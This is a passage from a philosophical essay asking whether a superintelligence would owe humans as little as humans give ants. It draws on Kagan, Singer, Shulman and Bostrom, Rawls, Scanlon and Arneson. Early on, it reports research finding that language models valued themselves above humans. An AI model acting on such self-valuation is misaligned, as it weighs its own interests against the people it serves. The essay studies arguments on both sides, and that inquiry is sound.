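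A second line of research asks models for many choices between pairs of outcomes and checks whether a single scale of value can account for them. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat the value a model puts on an outcome *x* as varying around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

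where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted means yield exchange rates, such as how many of one outcome a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues argue that these value systems become more coherent as models grow more capable, and they report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. A finding like that could come from loyalty to AIs, from a high estimate of an AI's capacities, or from a great deal of science fiction in the training text, and the ranking alone can't distinguish them.

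*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes in four domains, including animals, and again finds orderly answers. The fitted scales predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. But the paper also tests whether these preferences affect what the models do, and reports a gap between preferences and behavior. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting in which it is deployed. The paper then tests fifty other outcomes in the same way, including saving 100 bees and an AI gaining 100,000 AI processors. If these rankings also shift with the setting, there may be no single set of values to attribute to the model.

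Extrapolating from these answers to a superintelligence is harder still. Present models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, so their rankings of humans and animals may mostly restate human opinions. A superintelligence might be trained differently, and might revise what it had learned. The questions also don't put the model in the builder's position, because the model gives up nothing by answering, while the builder would have to give up a dam.

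The chimpanzee dilemmas also don't test whether more capable judges give less weight to the same animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also asked seventeen models of varying ability whether everyday remarks about using animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, were morally wrong. The more capable models didn't consistently condemn more or fewer of these remarks. The share condemned fell across successive versions of Google's Gemini, but was eight points higher in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 than in its chat model V3. The models differ much less in ability than a person and an ant do, and they also differ in training, so the comparison could easily miss a weak effect of the gap in ability between judge and animal.

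## Views on which moral weight rises with mental capacity

On a graded view, moral status rises with mental capacity and has no fixed top level, so a being with a richer mind deserves more consideration. Such views are the best defence of the gap premise because they are about what agents owe and don't depend on how humans happen to feel. They could be correct even though people treat animals inconsistently and disregard ants for a mixture of reasons.

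### Kagan's hierarchy

The most developed graded view is in Shelly Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan's overview of the book, derives the view from two thoughts. The first is that some beings have more of the features that make a being matter than others do. The second is that beings with more of these features should count for more, unless something explains why they shouldn't. The features include the capacity for well-being and the capacity to set and pursue goals. On this view, people therefore count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. One way to apply the view is to multiply a creature's well-being by its moral status, so that the same pain is worse in a person than in a mouse.

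This reasoning also allows for beings with a higher status than humans. Kagan accepts that such "superior beings" could exist, and finds this humbling but not unacceptable. He thinks they would still have strong duties towards us. He also thinks that animals count for less than people but for far more than we admit, and that their lower status does not excuse the way people treat them, which he calls a "moral horror".

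Kagan worries more about differences among people. If status follows capacity, then cleverer people should have slightly higher status than everyone else. His first reply is that these differences are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them in practice. For readers who want full equality, he suggests "practical realism", the view that the right moral rules are those that suit agents with our limited knowledge and motivation. People would make too many mistakes with a scale of a hundred levels, so the best rules for us probably have about half a dozen, with all normal adult humans on one level and insects and spiders on the lowest. Individuals could still move between levels. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a creature that wrote poetry and discussed its plans for next summer, it should have the status of a person.

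Kagan says we may need to add a few levels of moral status if we ever meet superior beings. But he keeps the number small because human judges are fallible, and he allows that better judges could handle more. A superintelligence might measure capacities very finely and act on what it found. Practical realism would then give it no reason to treat all humans as equals, let alone as its own equals. Kagan's protection for human equality may therefore depend on humans being the ones who apply the rules, though this doesn't refute his view.

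### Equal consideration of interests

Kagan's main opponents, philosophers such as Peter Singer, hold that equal interests count equally, however intelligent the being that has them. Kagan calls this unitarianism because it allows only one moral status. On this view, if a mouse and a professor each suffer a pain of the same intensity and length, the reasons to stop each pain are equally strong. Intelligence can still matter indirectly, by changing what a being has at stake. A person who dies may lose friendships and half-finished projects that a mouse never had, so a unitarian can save the person first without giving the person's interests extra weight.

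If Singer is right, the gap premise is false as a claim about what agents owe. A superintelligence's pain would count the same as a comparable human pain. On Singer's view, only beings that can feel have interests, so a superintelligence that felt nothing would have no interests to weigh against ours.

Kagan's chief argument against the view that people and animals have equal moral status is about how well-being is distributed. Most people think it would be very troubling if men were extremely well off and women extremely badly off. Mice are much worse off than people. If mice have the same status as people, Kagan argues, that inequality should trouble us too, and we should shift resources to mice, for instance by leaving out expensive cheeses for them. He finds this absurd and concludes that mice must have a lower status.

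Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, replies with a case from fantasy fiction. Elves and humans have roughly the same mental capacities, but elves live for many centuries. Readers of these stories don't think that elves should make enormous sacrifices to compensate humans for their short lives. An elven philosopher could therefore use Kagan's reasoning to conclude that humans have a lower status than elves, because if their status were equal, elves would owe humans massive priority, and they plainly don't. But the two are equals by Kagan's own standard, so the reasoning must be flawed.

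Crummett argues that people mind inequality much less when nature causes it than when other agents do. If they are right to mind it less, the gap between people and mice isn't very troubling even if mice are our equals. If they are wrong, our lack of concern about that gap is a poor guide to the moral status of mice. Kagan's argument fails in both cases, and replacing the elf with a superintelligence that lives ten thousand years wouldn't improve it. Crummett's reply doesn't address the more abstract argument that the features which make beings matter come in degrees, so the case for a graded view now rests mostly on that argument.

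### Greater claims without greater status

Equal consideration of interests gives humans less protection than it seems to. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish two ways in which a machine could have stronger moral claims than a person. A *super-patient* has a higher moral status, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. A *super-beneficiary* turns resources into well-being extremely efficiently. Super-patients are possible only if some graded view is right, but a super-beneficiary could have the stronger claim even if Singer is right, because a unitarian with one dose of medicine or one unit of electricity to give will usually give it where it does the most good.

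Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Some digital minds might need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as many months of life. Others might think faster and so fit more experience into each day. Designers might also give machines more intense pleasures than humans can have, and needn't copy the human imbalance between pain and pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution favored pains stronger than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves its reproductive prospects as much.

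Most of these advantages have little to do with intelligence. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes a planet-sized machine that feels vast pleasure every second but has no higher thought. If only pleasure and pain matter, this machine could have a far stronger claim on resources than any human, even though it might be less intelligent than an ant. A brilliant machine with faint feelings would have a weak claim on the same view. The beings that could outrank us are therefore not necessarily the superintelligent ones in the ant comparison.

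The first advantage on Shulman and Bostrom's list is that software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this conflates the possibility that one machine might outweigh one human with the possibility that a great many machines might together outweigh all humans. Copying produces more claimants, but it doesn't make any one of them a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters here because the ant comparison is between a single superior being and a single inferior one. A trillion digital minds of average human intelligence and equal status could outvote humanity and have a larger claim on a shared budget. Humans would then be in serious trouble because their equals outnumbered them, not because each human mattered less, as in the ant comparison.

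### What the comparison assumes about the scale

Even if moral status rises with intelligence, the moral argument still needs a further step. It has to show that if a superintelligence is as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants, then we would count for as little compared with it as ants do compared with us. Whether that follows depends on how status rises with intelligence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ant has a mental capacity of 1, a human 1,000 and a superintelligence 1,000,000, so that each has a thousand times the capacity of the one before. The table shows an ant's moral weight as a fraction of a human's, and a human's as a fraction of a superintelligence's, for several ways in which weight could depend on capacity.

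| How weight depends on capacity | Ant relative to human | Human relative to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to capacity | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Square root of capacity | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of capacity | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Proportional up to 100, then flat | 0.01 | 1 |
| Proportional up to 1,000, then rising with the square | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

All five views are graded in the sense that more capacity never means less weight, but the one that levels off isn't fully graded, because it sets a maximum weight. On the logarithmic formula the weights are 1, 4 and 7, so an ant counts for a quarter as much as a human, but a human counts for more than half as much as a superintelligence. If weight levels off somewhere between ants and humans, a superintelligence has the same weight as a human. But weight could also rise faster above the human level than below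 it, as in the last row, and then we would count for far less beside a superintelligence than ants count beside us.

The two columns match only for the proportional and square-root formulas, and there is a general reason for this. Let *w*(*c*) be the weight that goes with capacity *c*. Suppose that multiplying capacity by *r* always multiplies weight by the same factor *g*(*r*), wherever on the scale one starts:

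*w*(*rc*) = *g*(*r*) × *w*(*c*).

Multiplying capacity by *r* and then by *s* is the same as multiplying it once by *rs*, so *g*(*rs*) = *g*(*r*) × *g*(*s*). The only continuous positive functions with this property are powers, *g*(*r*) = *r*^*a* for some fixed number *a*. Setting *c* = 1 then gives

*w*(*c*) = *k* × *c*^*a*,

where *k* is the weight at a capacity of 1. With *a* = 1 weight is proportional to capacity, with *a* = ½ it follows the square root, and with *a* = 0 everyone counts the same. So equal ratios of capacity give equal ratios of weight at every scale only if weight is a power of capacity. Other formulas might happen to give matching ratios for one particular trio of beings, but nobody knows the capacity of a future superintelligence well enough to rely on a coincidence.

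The comparison therefore assumes one particular family of graded views, and the people who make it don't usually give a reason for choosing that family. Kagan's argument that status should rise with capacity doesn't supply one, because it doesn't determine how much status should rise with each increase in capacity. He himself proposes that status rises in a few broad steps.

The result also depends on the unit of intelligence, and there is no agreed unit. "As far above us as we are above ants" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale. On a logarithmic scale, the same three minds would have capacities of 0, 3 and 6, and someone could describe the superintelligence as only twice as capable as we are. Someone who measured the gap by subtraction, and wanted equal gaps to give equal weight ratios, would need an exponential formula instead of a power.

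A defender of the comparison could answer that it would be suspiciously convenient for the curve to bend exactly at the human level. Shulman and Bostrom also think it somewhat unlikely, from an impartial point of view, that the relation between the size of a mind and its value has a kink there, though they allow that it might if the idea of well-being is itself tied to human nature. This is a fair objection to views that put the top of the scale exactly at humans. But the curve could level off well below humans, as it does at 100 in the table, which would avoid the coincidence. Any animal above that point would then have the same moral weight as a human.

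There is also some reason to think that moral weight levels off as capacity rises. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel observes that we don't give more consideration to people who feel joy and misery more intensely, or who are more rational or creative, which fits the idea that everyone above some minimum has equal standing. He describes three ways a machine might still outrank us. It might have so much more of some valued capacity that the difference becomes one of kind. It might have a valuable property that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be able to split into a hundred copies and merge again, leaving it unclear whether to count it as one person or many. None of these supports a power formula. The second involves a property we lack entirely rather than more of one we share with ants, and the third raises the question of how many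 beings to count, not how much moral weight each one has.

### Adding up the ants

The proportional formula also implies that if each ant has 0.001 of a human's moral weight, a colony of 10,000 ants counts as much as ten humans. A builder who drowned the colony would have done something as bad as drowning ten people, and it would be monstrous to say "too bad for the ants". Almost nobody believes this. Doubt about whether ants feel anything lowers the figure, but even if there is only a one in ten chance that they do, the colony still counts as much as one human.

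Even if an ant counts for far less than a human, insects together could still outweigh humanity. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) combine two claims that they consider reasonable enough to take seriously. The first is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. The second is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. At a millionth of a human each, they would count for as much as ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. At a billionth each, they would still slightly outweigh humanity.

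Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also describe a runaway trolley that will destroy a colony of ten million ants unless someone diverts it towards a neighbour. If each ant has a millionth of a person's moral weight, the colony counts for as much as ten people, so someone should divert the trolley and kill the neighbour. Both think principles like these would drastically lower humanity's moral priority. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather revise the principles.

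Formulas that give humans more weight relative to a superintelligence can give ants even less plausible weight relative to humans. On the logarithmic formula, an ant counts for a quarter of a human, so the colony of 10,000 would count as much as 2,500 people. A defender of the power family could instead raise the exponent. With *a* = 4, an ant counts for a trillionth of a human, and all the world's insects together count for about ten million people, which is closer to what most people would accept. But a human would then count for a trillionth of a superintelligence, and eight billion humans together would count for less than a hundredth of one.

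That is probably the most alarming version of the moral argument, and it is at least consistent. But the reason for picking such a steep curve is weak. The defender chose *a* = 4 to fit our habit of ignoring ants, so the formula can't then be used to justify that habit. Anyone who thinks we ignore ants too much would choose a lower exponent.

People don't seem to weigh ants in proportion to their mental capacity, whatever exponent is used. Someone who gave each ant a fixed weight would care how many there were and, with enough ants, would give up the dam in Hawking's story. Most people never do this calculation. They may give ants no weight, doubt that ants feel, or refuse to add up many tiny claims against one large one. Or they may be bad at thinking about large numbers, in which case their behavior is weak evidence about any moral principle. In any of these cases, defenders of proportional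 weighting can't cite the way people treat ants as an example of it. If proportional weighting is correct, much of what people do to ants is wrong, and the builder in Hawking's story should have put the dam elsewhere.

### Lower priority and indifference

Graded views give humans some moral weight even if beings with far greater mental capacities exist. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) points out that Kagan distinguishes moral standing, which a being has if it counts in its own right, from moral status, which governs how others should treat it and, unlike standing, comes in degrees. The arrival of a superior being could lower humans' rank, but it wouldn't take away their standing. It also wouldn't reduce the weight of human interests if, as Kagan holds, that weight depends on humans' own capacities.

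Lower priority could still be very bad for us. Kagan thinks that rights should also vary with status, so that it takes less good to justify killing a fish than killing a person. If the same holds for beings with higher status than ours, it would take less to justify killing a human for the sake of such a being than for the sake of another human. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on a simple utilitarian view we ought to hand all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. That view still gives every human interest its full weight, but the same resources would do more good for the super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks the possibility that such beings' claims would dominate ours is a reason not to create them.

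How badly humans fare under these views depends largely on how scarce resources are and on whether the superior being must get the most good out of every unit. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, since advanced technology could make the total so large that a ten-thousandth of it would be far more than humanity has now. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge against moral error and partly to avoid conflict.

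The weights in the invented example also support a settlement of this kind. At 0.001 each, eight billion humans would count as much as eight million superintelligences, so a single machine could not justify destroying humanity to save itself, let alone to finish a project sooner. Graded views require an agent to give us at least some weight, so unlike an indifferent agent, it ought always to give up something to spare us, and perhaps a great deal to prevent human extinction.

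## Equal standing above a minimum in Rawls and Scanlon

Contractualists derive moral requirements from principles that people could agree to live under together. On the threshold version of contractualism, everyone whose capacities pass a set minimum has equal standing under those principles, however far some exceed it. A superintelligence therefore couldn't outrank us, as it could on graded views, where moral status keeps rising with mental capacity. John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon developed the two best-known threshold accounts. If either is correct, the ant comparison fails as a moral argument, because ants fall below the minimum, while humans and a superintelligence are both above it.

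### Rawls's two moral powers

Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own talents, wealth and values from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he argues that they would choose two principles. The first guarantees equal basic rights and liberties. The second requires fair opportunities in education and work, and includes the "difference principle", which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

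The two principles don't settle who has a claim to their protection. In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which features of human beings bring them under the principles of justice, when most people think animals fall outside them. He picks out two capacities, which he later called the two moral powers. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, which a person expresses in a plan of life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to apply principles of justice and act on them. A being needs both powers, but only to a minimum degree, and Rawls thinks nearly all humans meet it. He writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice", and he chose these capacities because a being needs them to take part in the agreement and keep it.

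An obvious objection is that people differ in every natural capacity, including these two, so no capacity could make them equal. Rawls answers with the *range property*, which everything within certain limits has equally. His example is being inside a circle. Points inside it have different coordinates, but they are all equally inside. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, and two points lie in the same direction from its centre, at distances of 0.9 and 1.1. The first point is much closer to the second than to the centre, but it is just as much inside the circle as the centre is, while the second is outside.

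The circle is misleading in one respect. It has an edge in every direction, whereas Rawls's range for moral persons has only a lower edge. Let *g* be a being's capacity for a conception of the good and *s* its capacity for a sense of justice. It qualifies when

*g* ≥ *g*₀ and *s* ≥ *s*₀,

where *g*₀ and *s*₀ are the minimums. A being with enormously higher values of *g* and *s* also qualifies, but it gets no more from doing so than a being that only just passes. (Whether there might be a second line higher up, above which status rises again, is a separate dispute.)

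In Rawls's view, differences above the minimum still have effects. Some people are unusually good at applying principles of justice and arguing about particular cases, and Rawls treats this skill as a natural asset like any other. Such people may become judges and receive the benefits of the office, subject to the difference principle, but they don't get greater basic liberties. A superintelligence that was the best judge in history could therefore have a claim to a seat on the court, but not to more rights than the people it judged.

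Rawls also thinks natural capacities seem a shaky basis for equality because people take for granted a theory that maximizes something. If the aim is to produce as much satisfaction as possible, differences in how much satisfaction people can feel or produce may be reasons to give them different rights. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being extremely efficiently, have strong claims for this reason. Rawls's theory has no total to maximize, so it gives no reason to look for such differences. He also rejects the proposal that society should contribute in the same proportion to the best life each person is capable of, partly because people with greater abilities might then have a stronger claim on resources.

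### Scanlon's test

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Unlike Rawls, he doesn't use a veil of ignorance. To test a principle that permits an act, we compare the strongest objection that any individual affected by it could make with the objections other individuals could make to a principle forbidding the act. Everyone involved wants principles that others with the same aim could also accept, so no one can object to a principle merely because another would suit them better. Each objection comes from a single individual, so a thousand people's small inconveniences don't add up to an objection as strong as one person's death.

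Suppose people live in the valley where Hawking's builder wants his reservoir, and he proposes a principle that anyone may flood an inhabited valley when it helps a project. A resident objects that she would drown. Under a principle forbidding the flood, the builder would object that he has to build somewhere else. His complaint is far weaker than hers, so she can reasonably reject his principle. The result is the same if the builder is a superintelligence. Its intelligence is not in itself an objection to forbidding the flood, and the resident's complaint is still stronger unless intelligence makes moving a dam a severe burden.

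Scanlon's test covers beings that can hold "judgment-sensitive attitudes", such as beliefs, intentions and resentment, which a being holds for reasons and tends to give up if it judges those reasons to be bad. He draws the boundary here because the test is about justifying conduct *to* others, and a being that can't assess reasons can't accept or reject a justification. He still thinks we have good reason to prevent animal suffering, and that someone who ignores it may act wrongly in a broader sense, but he considers this a different part of morality from what we owe to those who can ask us to justify ourselves.

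### Why two equal gaps could differ in kind

The earlier example used invented numbers, giving an ant a mental capacity of 1, a human 1,000 and a superintelligence 1,000,000. If the minimum is 500, ants fall below it, while humans and the superintelligence are both above it. The gap between humans and the superintelligence is the same as the gap between ants and humans when measured as a ratio, and far larger when measured by subtraction, but only the gap between ants and humans affects standing. This holds for any minimum between the capacities of ants and humans.

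Both accounts fit the own-capacities reading of the gap premise, so if humans are above the minimum now, the arrival of a superintelligence won't put them below it.

In section 77, Rawls says that the two powers are *sufficient* for a claim to equal justice and leaves open whether they are necessary. The section therefore doesn't show that ants have no such claim. The protection of humans depends only on sufficiency, so it would hold even if ants also had claims of justice. Rawls also points out that his theory gives no account of how people should treat animals and the rest of nature, so it can't be used to justify drowning an anthill.

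Even with equal standing, we wouldn't win every conflict. Scanlon's test compares burdens, and a superintelligence might have more to lose than we do. If deleting a machine would deprive it of ten thousand years of rich experience, its objection to deletion might be stronger than a human's objection to losing the last year of life. The machine would then have the stronger claim without having a higher status, just as a young patient might have a stronger claim to a transplant than a very old one. But most projects wouldn't give a superintelligence such a strong claim. If it wanted a valley for a data centre, it would have to show that building elsewhere was worse for it than death would be for one of us, which is hard to imagine if it could build anywhere else on the planet.

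### Persons that feel nothing

Rawls wrote section 77 with human beings in mind, but his condition doesn't mention species. In *Artificial Persons* (July 2026), Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argue that an AI system could in principle have both moral powers without feeling anything. They draw mainly on Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, where he treats the two powers as necessary as well as sufficient for counting as a full and equal member of society in questions of justice.

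Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider what each power involves. Understanding principles of justice requires knowing their content and the general beliefs that support them. Applying them requires working out, for example, whether a new law violates some group's basic liberties. Neither seems to require any particular feeling. The desire to act justly is a harder case. Some theories hold that desiring something partly consists in being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to come about, so a machine without feelings could not have this desire. Other theories require only a disposition to bring the thing about. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite deep disagreements about the mind, so he couldn't build a disputed theory of desire into it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this reply is correct but don't base their argument on it, since Rawls may simply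 have assumed that persons feel.

They also link the two powers to justification, which brings their reading of Rawls close to Scanlon. A being with a sense of justice can justify its actions to others. A being with a conception of the good has aims that others can help or obstruct, so others have something to justify to it. An animal has interests but no such conception, and on this view people owe it compassion rather than justice.

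*Artificial Persons* does not claim that today's systems have the two powers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that future models will develop the powers spontaneously, and expect that designers would have to build them in. To be a person, an AI system would also need memory and stable commitments, because a person exercises the two powers over a lifetime. It wouldn't need to be superintelligent, since ordinary humans are persons.

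If they are right, great intelligence doesn't guarantee a place above the minimum. A superintelligence might be able to recite every theory of justice and predict how any court would rule, yet have no inclination to act fairly. Its *s* would then be below the minimum. On the stricter version of the view in *Political Liberalism*, humans would have claims of justice and the superintelligence would not, which reverses the roles in the ant comparison. A powerful superintelligence could still harm humans, but it could not justify the harm by appealing to a higher standing.

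A superintelligence that had the two powers would belong to the same community of persons as humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to this possibility. They argue against adding a requirement of sentience to Rawls's conception and against abandoning the conception altogether. They also reject giving artificial persons exactly the same rights and duties as humans, because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they would cooperate. They tentatively favour the fourth response, which is to accept such systems as persons while rethinking what persons of such different kinds would owe one another.

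Treating artificial persons and humans identically would cause trouble. If an artificial person could run as ten thousand copies, a rule of one vote per person might let it decide every election. If it could restart from a backup, switching it off for a month might be closer to putting someone to sleep than to killing them. A twenty-year prison sentence might mean very little to it, or might feel like millennia if it thinks fast and feels anything.

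Once people accept that different persons can have different rights, a superintelligence might argue that humans should have fewer. The equal-standing view therefore needs to distinguish the content of a claim from the standing of the person who makes it. Someone who uses a wheelchair has a claim to a ramp that other people don't have, and nobody infers that she matters more or less than they do. Similarly, a human's claim to clean air and a machine's claim to a reliable power supply could be claims of equals. A rule that let machines use humans as raw material would violate equal standing, because it would serve machines by denying humans any claim to be left alive. Many cases would fall between these two, such as a rule that only machines may hold high office because they govern better.

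### Whether differences above the line should count

The protection depends on the minimum being the only point on the scale that affects standing. Rawls admits that he hasn't proved this. He says that his case isn't literally argument, and that his account of equality naturally completes the rest of his theory. The best-known attack on that account is in Arneson (1999), *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* Arneson describes someone who thinks that tall beings matter more than short ones and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If tallness is what matters, he asks, why doesn't someone who is seven feet tall matter more than someone who just reaches six? The same question applies to moral capacities, because people can be more or less committed to fairness, and better or worse at working out what is fair. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the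 basis of moral equality*, calls this kind of challenge the "variations objection".

Arneson thinks a defender can make the problem of where to put the line less serious by treating the line as thick, with a grey area between beings that clearly aren't persons and beings that clearly are. A being at the bottom of the grey area would then differ significantly from one at the top. But a thick line doesn't explain why differences above it don't affect moral status. Arneson imagines someone who claims that the most perceptive saints stand as far above the most brutish villains in moral status as the villains stand above beings that fall just short of being persons. He asks what is wrong with this claim. A superintelligence could ask humans the same question, with itself in the place of the saints.

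A defender of equal standing might look for a capacity that a being either has or lacks, so that differences of degree don't arise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings with desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. Arneson replies with two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind occasionally feels revulsion at its desire to graze and briefly wills that desire to stop, which doesn't make it a person. He gives a similar reply to the suggestion, which he finds in Kant, that the capacity to choose a goal is all or nothing. He imagines a creature that chooses a goal once a decade, three times in its life, and each time the goal is lunch. If the bare capacity were enough, this creature would be our equal. We value the ability to choose sensibly among complicated options, and that ability comes in degrees.

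The principle that luck shouldn't affect standing can't by itself explain why capacities above the minimum are irrelevant while the minimum itself matters. A person doesn't deserve to be born clever, nor a machine to have the architecture it was built with, but meeting the minimum is a matter of luck too. Rawls concedes that having the capacity for a sense of justice is a contingency, and says it is the only decisive one.

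A better defence starts from what the capacities are for. Unlike reaching six feet in height, being able to understand a claim, answer it and keep to an agreement makes something new possible. Similarly, an expert in contract law and a customer who barely understands a lease can both sign it, and the expert's greater skill doesn't entitle her to break it more freely. This explains why the minimum matters and why extra skill doesn't automatically bring extra protection. It doesn't fully answer Arneson, who could say that someone who is more reliably just has more justice to give, and so should receive more in return. But he distinguishes the worth people earn by their conduct from the status they have before they do anything. By that distinction, a scrupulously fair machine might earn more trust or gratitude than most humans without starting from a higher status.

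The legal theorist Jeremy Waldron stresses that range properties are familiar and often useful. A house a hundred yards inside the New Jersey border is as much in New Jersey as a house in the middle of the state. That is usually all we need to know, because the question is usually which state's law applies, but a driver heading for New York does care how far the house is from the border. Whether differences within a range matter therefore depends on why someone is asking. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks range properties are a trick, but it leaves open what purpose a judgement of basic equality serves.

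Waldron, in *One Another's Equals*, bases equality on several characteristics rather than one. According to Open Road Media's description of the book, these are reason, autonomy, moral agency and the ability to love, each of which every human could have to some extent. Including love makes it harder to rank a superintelligence above us, since a machine might exceed us in reason but be incapable of love. Arneson also considers adding sympathy, friendliness and love to the basis of equality, but points out that these come in degrees too. He says he compares as unfavourably with Mother Teresa in affection as with Einstein in intellect.

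VoegelinView's *One Another's Equals* quotes Waldron as saying that we enter the discussion with "a rough conviction that we are one another's equals", which then guides the search for properties. The review objects that the properties seem redundant if the conviction comes first. This objection is more serious when the argument is addressed to a superintelligence than when it is addressed to humans. Most of Waldron's readers already believe in human equality and want to understand it better. A machine might not share that belief, and an argument that assumes it would then give the machine no reason to adopt it.

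### A judge that can measure exactly

One justification for treating people as equals is that we are bad at measuring their capacities. Arneson sets out a version of this in which equality is a useful guideline with no deeper basis. The capacities that matter have many dimensions, people's behaviour is an unreliable sign of them, and prejudice distorts our judgement, so any official who tried to assign rights by capacity would make terrible mistakes. Like Kagan's practical realism, this justification wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that could measure our capacities exactly and without prejudice.

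Arneson doubts that we insist on equality only because people's capacities are hard to measure, and his examples support him. He says many people are indisputably more intelligent and more disposed to be moral than he is, but he thinks his right to live as he chooses should count as much as theirs. The American constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers people with severe cognitive disabilities, even though it is often fairly clear how limited their capacities are. If ignorance were the only basis for equality, better psychological tests would give people less reason to treat each other equally, and most people would find that conclusion repugnant.

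Ian Carter offers a reason that doesn't depend on ignorance. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that we can respect people by not evaluating them. Once we know that someone has the minimum capacities of a moral agent, we should treat them as opaque, meaning that we don't grade how well they reason or how firm their will is. For Carter, being graded like this is an indignity even when the grading is accurate, somewhat like being stared at naked. He accepts that teachers, doctors and employers sometimes need to evaluate people, but he thinks a state, for example, should not rank its citizens' powers of agency to decide what it fundamentally owes them.

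This answers the question about height in a way that Rawls does not. If Carter is right, differences above the minimum exist and may even be important, but acting on them would violate the respect owed to everyone who meets the minimum. Carter also has a reply to the view that respect itself should come in degrees. To decide how much opacity each person deserves, one would first have to examine and compare their capacities, which this kind of respect rules out.

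A superintelligence might be unable to avoid learning how capable each person is. It might judge the strength of someone's reasoning from a few lines of text, and a test of whether we are above the minimum might also reveal how far above it we are. Carter's idea can be adapted to this, because knowing a fact is different from using it. An election official who used to be a teacher may remember her former students' marks, but she still counts each of their votes once. A superintelligence could likewise know exactly how clever each of us is and ignore this when deciding whose life it may put at risk, while still using it to choose a suitable maths lesson for someone.

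Whether the machine has reason to leave the information out depends on why people do so. If humans decline to grade one another only because each of us would hate to be graded, a machine that nobody can grade has nothing to gain from the practice. Respect would then be a bargain, and agreements that depend on what each side can gain have well-known problems. Carter instead grounds respect in the dignity of the person being examined, which a perfectly accurate examiner can offend against as badly as a clumsy one. Exact measurement therefore removes the practical reasons for equality but not Carter's reason. A critic can still deny that this dignity matters more than getting the ranking right. A machine may also never have cared about being respected, in which case Carter's argument will seem much weaker to it.

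### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Any minimum high enough to exclude ants risks excluding some humans. Newborn babies have no plan of life and no sense of justice, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never have either. Arneson quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. McMahan's *Challenges to Human Equality* describes two problems. The "separation problem" is to find a morally significant difference between all humans and all other animals. The "equality problem" is to explain how all humans can be equals when some have psychological capacities no higher than those of certain animals.

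Rawls includes infants because his condition is the capacity to develop the two powers, whether or not the being has developed them. He describes this capacity as a potential that people ordinarily realize in due course. Babies therefore have full rights, which parents and guardians exercise for them. He thinks people who lose their powers temporarily, through accident or stress, are in a similar position. He accepts that those who lack the powers more or less permanently "may present a difficulty". He doesn't examine this difficulty, but assumes it wouldn't much affect his account. He adds that even if the powers were necessary, it would be unwise to deny anyone justice for lacking them, because doing so would put just institutions at risk.

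The appeal to potential needs limits. If any possible route to the two powers counted, advanced enough technology could give almost anything potential. Kagan's golden retriever, which a vitamin turns into a poet, would have had the rights of a person before taking the vitamin. Rawls's phrase "in due course" avoids this by counting only ordinary development. Arneson raises a different doubt by imagining a species of mouse that has human-level rational abilities in one half of its brain but never uses them, because it has an unshakeable desire to live as an ordinary mouse. He doesn't find it clear that these unused abilities would give the mouse the status of a human. A baby, unlike the mouse, will normally go on to use its abilities, which suggests that its status depends largely on its future use of the powers.

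An account that bases equal standing on individual potential would put some people below the minimum, along with animals. Arneson discusses a case from McMahan in which three people have the same severe cognitive disability. Bertrand Russell was injured at the height of his abilities, the second person had the same injury in infancy, and the third person's genes never allowed greater ability. Russell once had the two moral powers and the second person once had the potential for them, but the third never had even that potential.

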